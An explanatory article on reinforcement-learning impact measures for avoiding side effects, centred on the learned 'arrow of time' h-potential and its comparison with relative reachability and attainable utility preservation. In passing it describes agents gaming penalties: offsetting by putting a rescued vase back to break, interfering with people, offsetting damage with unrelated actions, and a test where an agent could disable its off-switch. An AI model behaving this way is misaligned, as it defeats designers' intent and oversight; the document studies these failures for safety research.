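# Learning the Arrow of Time: A Learned Irreversibility Measure as a Signal of Side Effects

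## Side effects and earlier ways of measuring an agent's impact

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a program, called the agent, a numerical reward for what it does, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent can cause harm that the reward does not account for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because a detour takes longer and breaking the vase does not lower the reward. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the task did not require and that the designer would not want.

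Some remedies for side effects penalize the agent for changes that are hard to undo. One of these uses the learned arrow of time, or h-potential, a function of the environment's state that increases when something happens that rarely happens in reverse. Nasim Rahaman, Steffen Wolf, Anirudh Goyal, Roman Remme and Yoshua Bengio proposed it in response to difficulties with earlier penalties. They worked in Heidelberg, at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen and at Mila in Montreal. They posted a first version in July 2019 and published a longer one, *Learning the Arrow of Time for Problems in Reinforcement Learning*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2020.

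### Terms, and the case for a general penalty

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state.

An impact measure is a number for how much an agent has changed its environment, and the designer subtracts it from the reward. In the common form the agent receives, at each step,

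$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $d$ is the measure, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The state $s'$ is the baseline, the state with which the measure compares what the agent brought about. The weight matters because some tasks require damage. A cooking robot cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette has to outweigh the penalty for the eggs, while the few seconds that a robot saves by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for the vase.

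Amodei and colleagues argued that penalizing specific accidents, such as broken vases, is not enough because a designer cannot foresee them all. A robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall. Many side effects are also alike across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty that works for one might work for the other. Disruptions also tend to be bad, because the existing state of a room partly reflects what people want.

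Researchers disagree about how well an impact penalty can work without information about what people want. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be useful without taking human values into account. She cited the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the water is special in some way, and nothing about the physical event distinguishes that case from one with ordinary water. Krakovna still thought a separate impact term would be useful, even if it drew on human preferences, because it would make the whole reward easier to interpret.

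### Comparing the world with and without the AI

The crudest measure of an agent's impact is the distance between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues rejected it because an agent penalized for this distance would resist every source of change, including the weather and other people. The distance also depends on how the designer describes the state, so a spinning fan can count as constant under one description and always changing under another.

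Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, replaced the starting state with a world in which nobody had successfully switched the AI on. They had very powerful systems in mind, for which even "make paperclips" is a dangerous goal, and gave such a system the utility function $U = u - \mu R$. Here $u$ is the ordinary goal, $R$ the penalty for impact and $\mu$ its weight. They put an upper bound on $u$ but not on $R$, so no gain on the task could outweigh unlimited disruption.

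To define $R$, let $X$ be the event that the AI comes on. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that "the AI stayed off" is a real possibility with probabilities attached. The two worlds will always differ in the position of some particles. They therefore described each world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and set

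$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The penalty is the largest change that switching on the AI causes in the probability of any combination of values for these quantities. An AI that took over the world would almost certainly change at least one of them.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. A designer could start with $\mu$ so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it, but a single small reduction might take the AI from doing nothing straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe value of $\mu$, since even the news that the AI had done something could alter economic policy or the course of AI research. They ran no experiments. Later work mainly adopted their comparison with inaction.

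A symmetric distance between worlds has another defect, as Krakovna (2018) pointed out in *AI Safety*. It penalizes the agent as much for saving a vase that would have broken as for breaking one that would have survived. Reachability, meaning how easily the agent can get from one state to another, distinguishes these cases because breaking a vase is far easier than restoring it.

### Keeping a way back

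Reachability entered the field through a different concern, that a learning robot might wreck itself. A model helicopter cannot recover from a crash, yet most exploration algorithms assumed ergodicity, meaning that every state is reachable from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, dropped this assumption and restricted the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return to its home state. A policy is $\delta$-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, some return policy would bring it back to that state with probability at least $\delta$.

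The agent does not know the environment's dynamics exactly, so this probability is an average over all the dynamics it considers possible. The same return policy must be used for all of them, because knowing that a route back exists does not help an agent that cannot tell whether the route goes up or left. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient exact method. They instead enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check, although this meant missing some exploration. Their agent explored grids of up to 50 by 100 cells. The method needs an explicit probabilistic model of the environment.

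Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, avoided the need for the model by training a second policy. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy learns to return the environment to its starting state. Before each forward action, the algorithm checks the reset policy's Q-value, which estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action and then tries to reset. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the Q-value estimates the probability of a successful reset. If the Q-value is below a threshold, the algorithm cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.

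In a small gridworld, a toy environment of square cells, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the solution. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method matched ordinary training with half the manual resets, and with a simulated cheetah running near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many. The method requires a second policy and a hand-written reward for it, such as a high value for standing upright.

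Both methods use the ability to return to an earlier state as a constraint. If strict, this constraint would forbid making the omelette, however large the reward. Penalizing the loss of reachability instead avoids this but creates a new problem.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

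$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the best achievable probability of ever arriving. A smaller value also counts the time that the trip takes. The obvious penalty is then $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting from the current state back to the baseline.

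A robot is in a room with two vases that nobody can mend, and the baseline is the room with both vases whole. If $\gamma_r = 1$ and we ignore the robot's position, breaking the first vase makes the baseline unreachable and raises the penalty from 0 to its maximum of 1. Breaking the second leaves the penalty at 1, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to spare the second vase. Krakovna called this the "what the hell effect". It also appears when the task requires an irreversible action. For example, once a cooking robot has cracked an egg, setting fire to the kitchen adds no penalty.

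Relative reachability repairs this by asking about every state instead of the baseline alone. For each state $s$ in the set of states $S$, it measures how much harder $s$ is to reach now than it would be from the baseline, counts only the losses, and takes the average:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right).$$

The room has four states: both vases whole, only the left one whole, only the right one whole, and neither whole. The robot can reach all four from the baseline. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of them, and the penalty is 1/2. After it breaks the other, it can no longer reach three, and the penalty is 3/4. Breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty, but only half as much as breaking the first, and in a room full of vases the tenth would add less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggested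 learning weights for the states from human feedback, which could change those proportions.

Relative reachability was tested on a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small environments for safety problems. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it sideways to a spot where the agent can still move it. Neither push can be undone exactly, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple penalty is therefore at its maximum on both routes, and the agent took the short one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one.

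### What to compare with

The choice of baseline also affects the agent's incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every irreversible event, including those it didn't cause, so it has an incentive to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues called this interference. For example, the agent takes a plate of sushi away from a person about to eat it, because eating the sushi would make every state that contains it unreachable.

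The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start. It removes that incentive because the sushi disappears in the baseline too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But if the task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt, the vase breaks in the baseline, and the agent is penalized for deviating from it for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good effect its task was meant to have.

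A third choice, stepwise inaction, compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so breaking it would be penalized. Because a single step can miss delayed damage, the method also has to simulate doing nothing from both states and compare the outcomes. In the gridworld tests, relative reachability with this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

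Two years later, Krakovna and several of the same colleagues withdrew their support for the stepwise inaction baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020). They considered an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, but the open door then becomes the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. The designer wants the agent to offset its earlier action by closing the door. They recommended going back to the plain inaction baseline, and Krakovna later told AXRP that the task reward could prevent the bad kind of offsetting by rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is whole, rather than once for rescuing it.

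*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in attainable rewards instead of reachable states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty sums how much an action raises or lowers the agent's ability to earn each reward, compared with doing nothing for one step. Relative reachability is a special case of this method. The auxiliary reward functions can be random, and in one gridworld five of them were enough to prevent the side effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight as the system runs.

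### What these methods require

All of these penalties require specifying what would happen by default, which is hard outside a gridworld. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so a measure that compares outcomes with doing nothing would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee on the seats. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also points out that "doing nothing" has two meanings. Armstrong and Levinstein meant that the agent was never deployed, while in later papers it means that the agent is present but idle, in which case its presence can still influence the environment.

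Computation is the other obstacle. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, so its computation grows at least with the square of the number of states, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to determine what would have followed from inaction. The reset method needs no simulator but requires training a second policy. Attainable utility preservation can also run without a simulator, but it must then learn a value function for every auxiliary reward. That version failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch, because it missed the delayed effect.

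Rahaman and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a measure of how hard a change is to undo. They wanted a neural network to learn the measure from recordings of an agent moving about, without a simulator, a second trained policy or a specified default course of events.

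## How the h-potential is defined and learned

The h-potential gives every state $s$ a number $h(s)$ that is larger for states that tend to come later. In a room where an agent keeps bumping into vases, for example, $h$ should increase with the number of broken vases. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, defined $h$ as the solution to an optimization problem that needs only recorded states, without rewards or labels for damage.

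### The objective

Suppose that an agent follows some policy and we record its trajectories, meaning the sequences of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ that it passes through. The average change in $h$ from one recorded state to the next is

$$J[h] = \mathbb{E}\left[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\right],$$

and the h-potential is the function that maximizes

$$J[h] + \lambda\, T[h].$$

Here $T$ is a regularizer, a term that stops $h$ from growing without limit, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without $T$ there would be no best $h$, because doubling $h$ doubles $J$.

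Reversible changes cancel out in $J$. If the agent walks back and forth between cells A and B, each step from A to B contributes $h(B) - h(A)$ and each step back contributes $h(A) - h(B)$. When the two are equally common, the total is zero for any $h$, so assigning A and B different values doesn't increase $J$. Broken vases don't mend themselves, so the recordings contain transitions from whole to broken but none from broken to whole. Giving the broken state a larger value than the whole state therefore increases $J$.

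Rahaman and colleagues interpret the potential difference $\eta(s \to s') = h(s') - h(s)$ as how hard the change from $s$ to $s'$ is to undo. Because $\eta$ is the difference between two values of the same function, its values along a path sum to the potential difference between the path's endpoints, and reversing a transition flips its sign.

### How far h rises

The size of each rise depends on the regularizer. The one that Rahaman and colleagues used in most of their experiments is the trajectory regularizer,

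$$T[h] = -\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\right)^2\right],$$

which penalizes every change in $h$, up or down. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of all recorded transitions runs from A to B and a fraction $b$ runs from B to A, and write $x$ for $h(B) - h(A)$. These transitions contribute

$$(f - b)\,x - \lambda (f + b)\,x^2$$

to the objective, which is largest at

$$x = \frac{f - b}{2\lambda (f + b)}.$$

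The step in $h$ from A to B is zero if transitions between them are split evenly between the two directions, $0.8/(2\lambda)$ if 90% go from A to B, and $1/(2\lambda)$, the maximum, if all of them do. The step depends only on this proportion, so a rare one-way transition gets as large a step as a common one, provided the recordings contain enough examples for the network to learn it.

The length of the recordings also affects the step in $h$. Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and at every step it moves to B with probability 0.9 and to A otherwise, whatever its current state. Half of the recordings start in A and half in B. If each recording lasts one step, 90% of the switches run from A to B, and the step in $h$ is $0.8/(2\lambda)$. If each lasts ten steps, the step in $h$ falls to about $0.19/(2\lambda)$, because the environment is in equilibrium after the first step and switches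 in the two directions are then equally common. A transition that never runs backwards keeps its full step however long the recordings are, but the recordings have to start before it happens. If every vase in a room is already broken when recording starts, the recordings contain no examples of a vase breaking.

Rahaman and colleagues worked out exact solutions for small environments with known transition probabilities. They first tried an L2 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the squared values of $h$ instead of its changes. With this penalty, $h(s)$ is proportional to the probability of being in $s$ at the end of a recording minus the probability of being there at the start, so what happens in between has no effect. In a chain of four states that always runs $s_1 \to s_2 \to s_3 \to s_4$, the L2 penalty yields values proportional to $(-1, 0, 0, 1)$. The potential doesn't change at the middle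 step, although that step is as irreversible as the others, and a chain that visited $s_3$ before $s_2$ would get the same values. With the trajectory regularizer, the values are proportional to $(-3/2, -1/2, 1/2, 3/2)$, so $h$ increases by the same amount at each step.

Their proofs don't quite cover the loss they used in training. The proofs penalize the square of the average change in $h$ at each time step, whereas the training loss penalizes the average of the squared change. The two differ when transitions run both ways, because opposite changes cancel when averaged before squaring. In the two-state environment, let $\alpha$ be the probability of moving to B. The penalty in the proofs, used alone, makes the step in $h$ proportional to $1/(2\alpha - 1)$. The step at $\alpha = 0.6$ is then five times the step at $\alpha = 1$, so the more reversible transition appears less reversible. Rahaman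 and colleagues avoided this by adding an L2 penalty, which must be strong enough for the step to grow with $\alpha$ all the way to 1. The training loss doesn't have this problem, as the formula for $x$ shows.

### Loops

The formula for $x$ treats each pair of states separately, which is possible only if the transitions form no loops. Suppose an environment always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. No step is ever reversed, so the formula would give each one a rise of $1/(2\lambda)$. But $h$ has only one value in each state, so its changes around the loop must add up to zero. If all three steps are equally common, $J$ is zero for every $h$, and the regularizer makes $h$ constant.

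With the trajectory regularizer, finding $h$ is a least-squares fit. Each pair of states has a preferred change in $h$, and the best $h$ matches these changes as closely as possible, giving more weight to pairs with more transitions. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, analysed the same kind of fit as a way to rank items, such as films, from pairwise comparisons. They split the comparisons into a part that a single score per item can reproduce and a cyclic part, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The cyclic part remains in the error of the fit, and a large error means the data have no sensible overall ranking. For the h-potential, the same error would show how much one-way motion $h$ fails to capture.

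A constant $h$ around the loop is reasonable if the length of the trip doesn't matter, because the agent can return to any state by going round. But Rahaman and colleagues pointed out that two states with no path between them in either direction can also have the same $h$, so equal values don't guarantee a way back.

### Training

Most environments have too many states for an exact solution, so a neural network takes a state as input and outputs $h$. Training has four steps:

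1. Run the random policy many times and store the trajectories.
2. Pick a stored trajectory and a time step at random, and look up the states $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$.
3. Compute the loss $-[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)]$, adding $\lambda[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)]^2$ if using the trajectory regularizer.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat from step 2.

In practice, each update uses a batch of these pairs. For a 7-by-7-cell room containing vases, Rahaman and colleagues used 4,096 recordings of 128 steps, a network with two layers of 256 units, and 10,000 updates. They ran all their experiments on one workstation with two graphics cards.

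They also found that early stopping, which ends training before $h$ grows very large, worked "surprisingly well" as a regularizer when they combined it with standard methods for limiting the network's weights or the size of its updates. The scale of $h$ is then more or less arbitrary, because it depends on when training ended. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2020), in *Learning entropy production via neural networks*, objected that the learned quantity "had no scale" and so was not physically well defined. The trajectory regularizer does set a scale, because a one-way step outside any loop has height $1/(2\lambda)$, but the designer still chooses $\lambda$. A safety penalty based on $h$ therefore needs a weight that suits the particular training run.

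### Whose behaviour to record

What tends to happen in an environment depends on who is acting in it. Rahaman and colleagues gave the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of this person's work, broken pots regularly become whole, so $h$ would rise with each repair, and whole pots would count as the later, harder-to-undo state. They called such policies "demonic", after Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules and so reverses the usual increase in entropy.

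Averaging over all possible policies would make the skilled repairer's influence negligible, but nobody can compute that average for an interesting environment. Rahaman and colleagues instead use a reference policy that picks every action uniformly at random. Random actions can easily break a pot but will almost never repair one. The resulting $h$ measures what is hard to undo by acting at random, which can differ from what is hard for a competent agent to undo.

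Random actions also explore poorly. An agent that moves at random may never open a certain door, and the recordings then contain no data about the room behind it. In *ICLR Rebuttals*, a set of draft replies to the conference's reviewers, Rahaman and colleagues called this perhaps the most important issue they had not addressed. They noted that researchers who train models of an environment often use random actions too, and suggested off-policy learning as a remedy. An exploring agent would collect the recordings, and training would reweight each transition by how likely the random policy was to produce it. They left this for future work.

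The exploration problem also arose on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Rahaman and colleagues avoided it by starting each recording at a random position and speed, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. They suggested that recordings from an exploratory policy might make this unnecessary, but did not test this.

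### Friction and free energy

A second condition is that the environment must be dissipative, meaning that some changes run mostly one way, for example through friction or breakage. A frictionless billiard table without pockets fails this condition. If a ball starts at a random place and moves in a random direction, its position and direction are just as random later on, so no function of them can rise on average, and $h$ is constant. Many environments meet the condition. Bricks in the game Breakout disappear for good, and friction slows a pendulum.

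Rahaman and colleagues tested the $h$-potential on Mountain Car. The standard version has no friction, so they added a term that slows the car in proportion to its speed. With friction, $h$ was largest when the car stood still at the bottom of the valley, and the values of $-h$ at zero speed roughly traced the height of the terrain. Without friction, $h$ was about a tenth as large, and it was flat except near the edges of the state space.

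The experiment confirms that $h$ detects dissipation, but it also shows that a rise in $h$ need not mean damage. When a car rolls to the bottom of a valley, $h$ rises because random pushes on the pedals rarely get the car out again. But the car has not harmed anything, and a good driver can get it out.

Rahaman and colleagues also compared $h$ with the free energy of a simulated particle that moves at random in a bowl-shaped energy landscape. The free energy is the average energy minus a constant times the entropy, which measures how spread out the particle's possible positions are. A theorem by Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto implies that this free energy can only fall over time. Rahaman and colleagues averaged $-h$ over many simulated particles at each time, rescaled and shifted the curve to fit the free energy, and found good but imperfect agreement.

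This is weak evidence of a deeper connection, because both curves fall and then level off, and many such curves would look alike after rescaling and shifting. The average of $h$ also cannot match the free energy in general, because $h$ depends on the position of one particle, while entropy depends on the whole distribution of positions.

Lier (2025), in *Machine Learning the H-theorem*, ran a related test in which the network does receive information about the whole distribution. He simulated 1,000 colliding disks and gave the network all their velocities at once. The loss rewards larger outputs for later states, but it standardizes the outputs first, so changing their overall scale cannot reduce it. After rescaling and shifting for each run, the network's output closely followed Boltzmann's H-functional, a classical measure of how far a gas is from equilibrium. Lier started every run with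 all disks at the same speed, and he noted that testing other starting conditions would show whether the network had learned a general property of such gases or only a way to track this one path to equilibrium.

### Why not use a forward model or a count?

The reviewers asked for a comparison with simpler methods. One is to learn a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current one, and to compute from it the log-ratio

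$$\log \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p(s \mid s')}.$$

The log-ratio of a step's forward and reverse probabilities is zero if the step is equally likely in both directions and large if the reverse step is rare. But it is undefined for states not linked by a single step, because both probabilities are zero. The h-potential can compare any two states, such as a tidy room and the same room an hour later. One could add up log-ratios along a path between the two states, but if there are loops, the sum can depend on the path.

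The log-ratio also becomes infinite when the reverse step is impossible, which is the usual case with broken vases. Kim and colleagues encountered this in practice. They trained a network to estimate a log-ratio directly from trajectories, without a forward model, comparing how often each transition and its reverse occur. For two beads joined by springs and held at different temperatures, the estimates matched the exact values almost perfectly. In another simulation, where a particle had to climb a high energy barrier to make the reverse step, a recording of a million steps would often not contain that step even once, and the estimate diverged. The trajectory regularizer keeps the value finite:

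| Share of transitions A to B / B to A | Step in $h$, in units of $1/(2\lambda)$ | Log-ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 100% / 0% | 1 | infinite |

For a single pair of states, the two columns contain the same information, because the step in $h$ equals $\tanh(L/2)$ in these units, where $L$ is the log-ratio. In a one-way loop, however, the log-ratio is infinite at every step, while $h$ is constant.

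A reviewer also suggested that a simple statistical estimate from the same recordings would detect broken vases in a 7 by 7 room. In *ICLR Rebuttals*, Rahaman and colleagues agreed that one could design such an estimator by hand, but said they aimed to learn one. They also agreed that a well-trained forward model contains more information than $h$, and argued that it is unnecessary for measuring irreversibility alone. These are reasonable arguments for simplicity, but they do not show that $h$ is more accurate than either alternative, and the replies offered no experiment comparing them.

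Later work on a related problem partly supports the reviewers. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained one model to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one, then used the difference between their log-likelihoods to detect faults such as corrupted sensor readings. Across six environments, this difference worked no better than the forward model alone, which detected faults sooner. Detecting a fault is a different task from judging whether a change can be undone, so the result is only weak evidence about side effects such as broken vases. But it shows that adding a measure of irreversibility does not always improve on a good forward model.

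Counting can work in small environments. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, kept a table of how often the agent returned to the same state within $K$ steps of taking each action there. This includes returns that take several steps, which the single-step log-ratio misses. They penalized actions with a low return rate and also let the agent jump back to its previous state when an action looked bad. In a small grid with a cliff, falls dropped by more than 99.8%, though they found in their own tests that most of the improvement came from the jumps back. The table works only if the agent repeatedly visits exactly the same states. In a room with many possible arrangements of vases, or with continuous positions and speeds, most states occur at most once. A neural network can still assign them a value of $h$ because they resemble states in its training data.

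## Using the potential to detect and penalize side effects

Once a network has learned $h$, a designer can use the potential difference $\eta(s \to s') = h(s') - h(s)$ to detect and penalize side effects. Its sign shows which of two states tends to come later. Rahaman and colleagues contrasted it with an earlier network by Savinov and colleagues, which estimated whether a random policy could get between two states within a set number of steps. That estimate can show that a whole vase and a broken one are a step apart, but not which comes first.

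Potential differences add up along a path, so the value for breaking a hundred vases is the sum of the values for each break. Rahaman and colleagues reported that these values were about equal in their experiments, which used rooms of 49 cells with a vase in about half the cells. If the values stay equal, the total for a hundred vases is about a hundred times the value for one. Under relative reachability, by contrast, each further vase adds less than the one before.

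### The penalty

Rahaman and colleagues proposed giving the agent the reward

$$\hat r_t = r_t - \beta \max\left(\eta(s_{t-1} \to s_t),\, 0\right),$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The maximum clips negative values of $\eta$ to zero, so the agent pays when $h$ rises and gets nothing when it falls.

Without the clipping, and without discounting, the penalties over an episode of $T$ steps would add up to

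$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1})\right] = \beta\left[h(s_T) - h(s_0)\right],$$

because all the values in between cancel. The agent would pay only for the difference between the last state and the first, and any later repair would earn a refund. That seems fair to an agent that breaks a vase and then mends it. But $h$ is a single number, so the agent could also break a vase and recover the cost by lowering $h$ in some unrelated way, such as watering a wilting plant.

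Clipping stops the agent from gaining reward when $h$ falls, but it makes errors in $h$ more harmful. Suppose that $h$ wrongly rises by 0.1 when the agent steps to the left and falls by 0.1 when it steps back. Without clipping, the two errors would cancel, but with clipping the agent loses $0.1\beta$ of reward on every round trip. Passing $\eta$ through a step function, which Rahaman and colleagues mentioned and later used, can prevent this. The penalty is then zero for rises below a threshold and a fixed amount for larger ones.

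They also proposed using $-\eta$ as a curiosity reward, which encourages the agent to reach states that a random policy rarely reaches, such as the hilltop in Mountain Car. They expected this reward to work less well when the task itself requires irreversible steps.

### Detecting broken vases and stuck boxes

The main test of detection used the 7-by-7 room mentioned earlier. Each episode has a new arrangement of vases, and a vase disappears when the agent walks into its cell. Rahaman and colleagues plotted the trained $h$ along a random trajectory. It stayed level while the agent moved about, and it rose in a step whenever a vase broke. The plot of $\eta$ therefore has spikes of roughly equal height, one at each breakage.

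The network had no labels for vases or damage, so this result is good evidence that it can learn to detect a one-way change from the training objective alone. The test is also an easy one, because breaking vases is the only irreversible thing that can happen in the room.

Rahaman and colleagues then added distractions to the state. The first was an image of random pixels, redrawn at every step. It made $\eta$ noisier between the spikes, but the spikes remained clearly visible. The second was a clock, an image whose pixels all had the value $t/128$ at step $t$. The clock affected the network's output and shifted the whole $\eta$ signal up by a constant, although most of the spikes remained visible. The plain clipped penalty would include this constant at every step, even if the agent did nothing.

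The vase experiments used weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, and the spikes might disappear under the trajectory regularizer. With that regularizer, the ideal rise in $h$ for a transition that never runs backwards is $1/(2\lambda)$. If the state includes a clock, no transition ever runs backwards, so $h = t/(2\lambda)$ is optimal at every step and $\eta$ is the same whether or not a vase breaks. A designer can leave an explicit clock out of the state, but a draining battery or a shadow moving across the floor provides much the same information.

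Curiosity methods based on prediction error have the opposite weakness, as Rahaman and colleagues noted in *ICLR Rebuttals*. Static distracts them because no model can predict it, but a clock stops distracting them once a good enough model learns to predict it. They suggested that the two approaches might complement each other.

A harder test used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and irreversible pushes can be hard to spot. Rahaman and colleagues trained $h$ on random play, with a new solvable map for each trajectory. On maps not used in training, $h$ rose sharply when a box was pushed against a wall and stayed level while the agent walked around or pushed a box across open floor. They also collected the 200 of 8,000 transitions with the largest rises in $h$, and the examples they showed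 were pushes against walls.

The potential can fall again if the agent gets a box away from the wall, so a push against a wall is a warning sign but does not always make the puzzle unsolvable. The push may even be necessary, since some of the marked squares can lie beside walls, and a penalty on $\eta$ would then penalize the agent for solving the puzzle.

### Training an agent with the penalty

In one experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained an agent with the penalty, again in the room with vases. The agent had 30 steps to reach a goal. It received +1 for each step toward the goal and −1 for each step away from it, with a further −0.1 on every step and −10 if it ran out of time. For the "safe" agent, they set $\beta = 4$ and used a step function that was 0 for $\eta$ below 5,000 and 1 otherwise. The large threshold reflects the arbitrary scale of $h$ in that training run.

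With these numbers, the agent does much better by going around a vase than by breaking it. A detour of two extra steps takes the agent one cell farther from the goal and then one cell closer, so the distance rewards cancel and the detour reduces the total reward by 0.2. Breaking a vase reduces it by 4, as much as 40 extra steps would, which is more steps than the agent has.

The safe agent broke fewer vases than an agent trained without the penalty, but it also reached the goal less often. Rahaman and colleagues plotted both results over the course of training, with 100 test episodes at each point. They considered the trade-off unsurprising, and had not ensured that the goal could be reached without breaking a vase.

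But blocked rooms may not explain the whole loss. Running out of time subtracts 10 from the reward, on top of the deduction for each step, so an agent without a clear path still does better by breaking one or two vases than by giving up. A perfectly trained agent would reach the goal in many of the blocked rooms too, so the penalty may have caused some of the failures by making the task harder to learn.

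The step function also makes this a narrower test than one might expect from the formula. If the detector works, the agent receives a penalty of 4 for each broken vase, just as it would under a hand-written rule. So the experiment tests whether $h$ can replace a hand-written vase detector, but it includes no agent with such a detector for comparison. The designer must also know which spikes come from vases before setting the threshold just below them. If several kinds of irreversible change produced spikes of different heights, the designer would have to decide which to penalize.

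### A comparison on the conveyor belt

One reviewer asked whether the learned arrow of time could solve the environments that Krakovna and colleagues used, and how it compared with relative reachability. Rahaman and colleagues promised in *ICLR Rebuttals* to investigate, and pointed out that their method, unlike relative reachability, needs no model of the environment.

In one of those environments, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to take it off. DeepMind's code for *AI Safety Gridworlds* computes an official score, hidden from the agent, that adds 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and subtracts 50 if the vase breaks. The table shows how four possible policies would score.

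| Policy | What happens to the vase | Official score | Lasting change to the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Leaves the belt and stays in the open | +50 | None |
| Inept | Leaves the belt and ends up in a corner | +50 | Stuck |
| Malicious | Leaves the belt, then goes back on and breaks | 0 | Broken |
| Passive | Stays on the belt and breaks | −50 | Broken |

A measure of irreversibility should differ from the official ranking. It should rate the good policy as safer than the inept one, because nobody can push a vase out of a corner. The official score has no penalty for corners. The measure should also rate the malicious and passive policies about equally, because both end with the vase broken. Their official scores differ by 50 points only because the malicious policy earns points for rescuing the vase before putting it back.

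Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in this environment. They ran each version of their penalty 20 times and chose the best of eight penalty weights for each. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 is the best possible score, because the reward for rescuing the vase was enough to make it do so. The environment therefore tests whether a penalty makes good behaviour worse, and some penalties did. Discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0, because the agent rescued the vase and then put it back.

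A penalty on $h$ should avoid this failure. Putting the vase back leads to it breaking, which raises $h$, so the agent would be penalized. This follows from the formula, but it would take a training run to find out whether an agent learns not to put the vase back.

### Changes the agent did not cause

The penalty has no baseline for what would have happened anyway, so the agent is penalized for every rise in $h$, whatever caused it. On the conveyor belt this helps, because a passive agent is penalized when the vase breaks and so has another reason to rescue it. In other environments it gives the agent the wrong incentive or adds a penalty that the agent cannot avoid.

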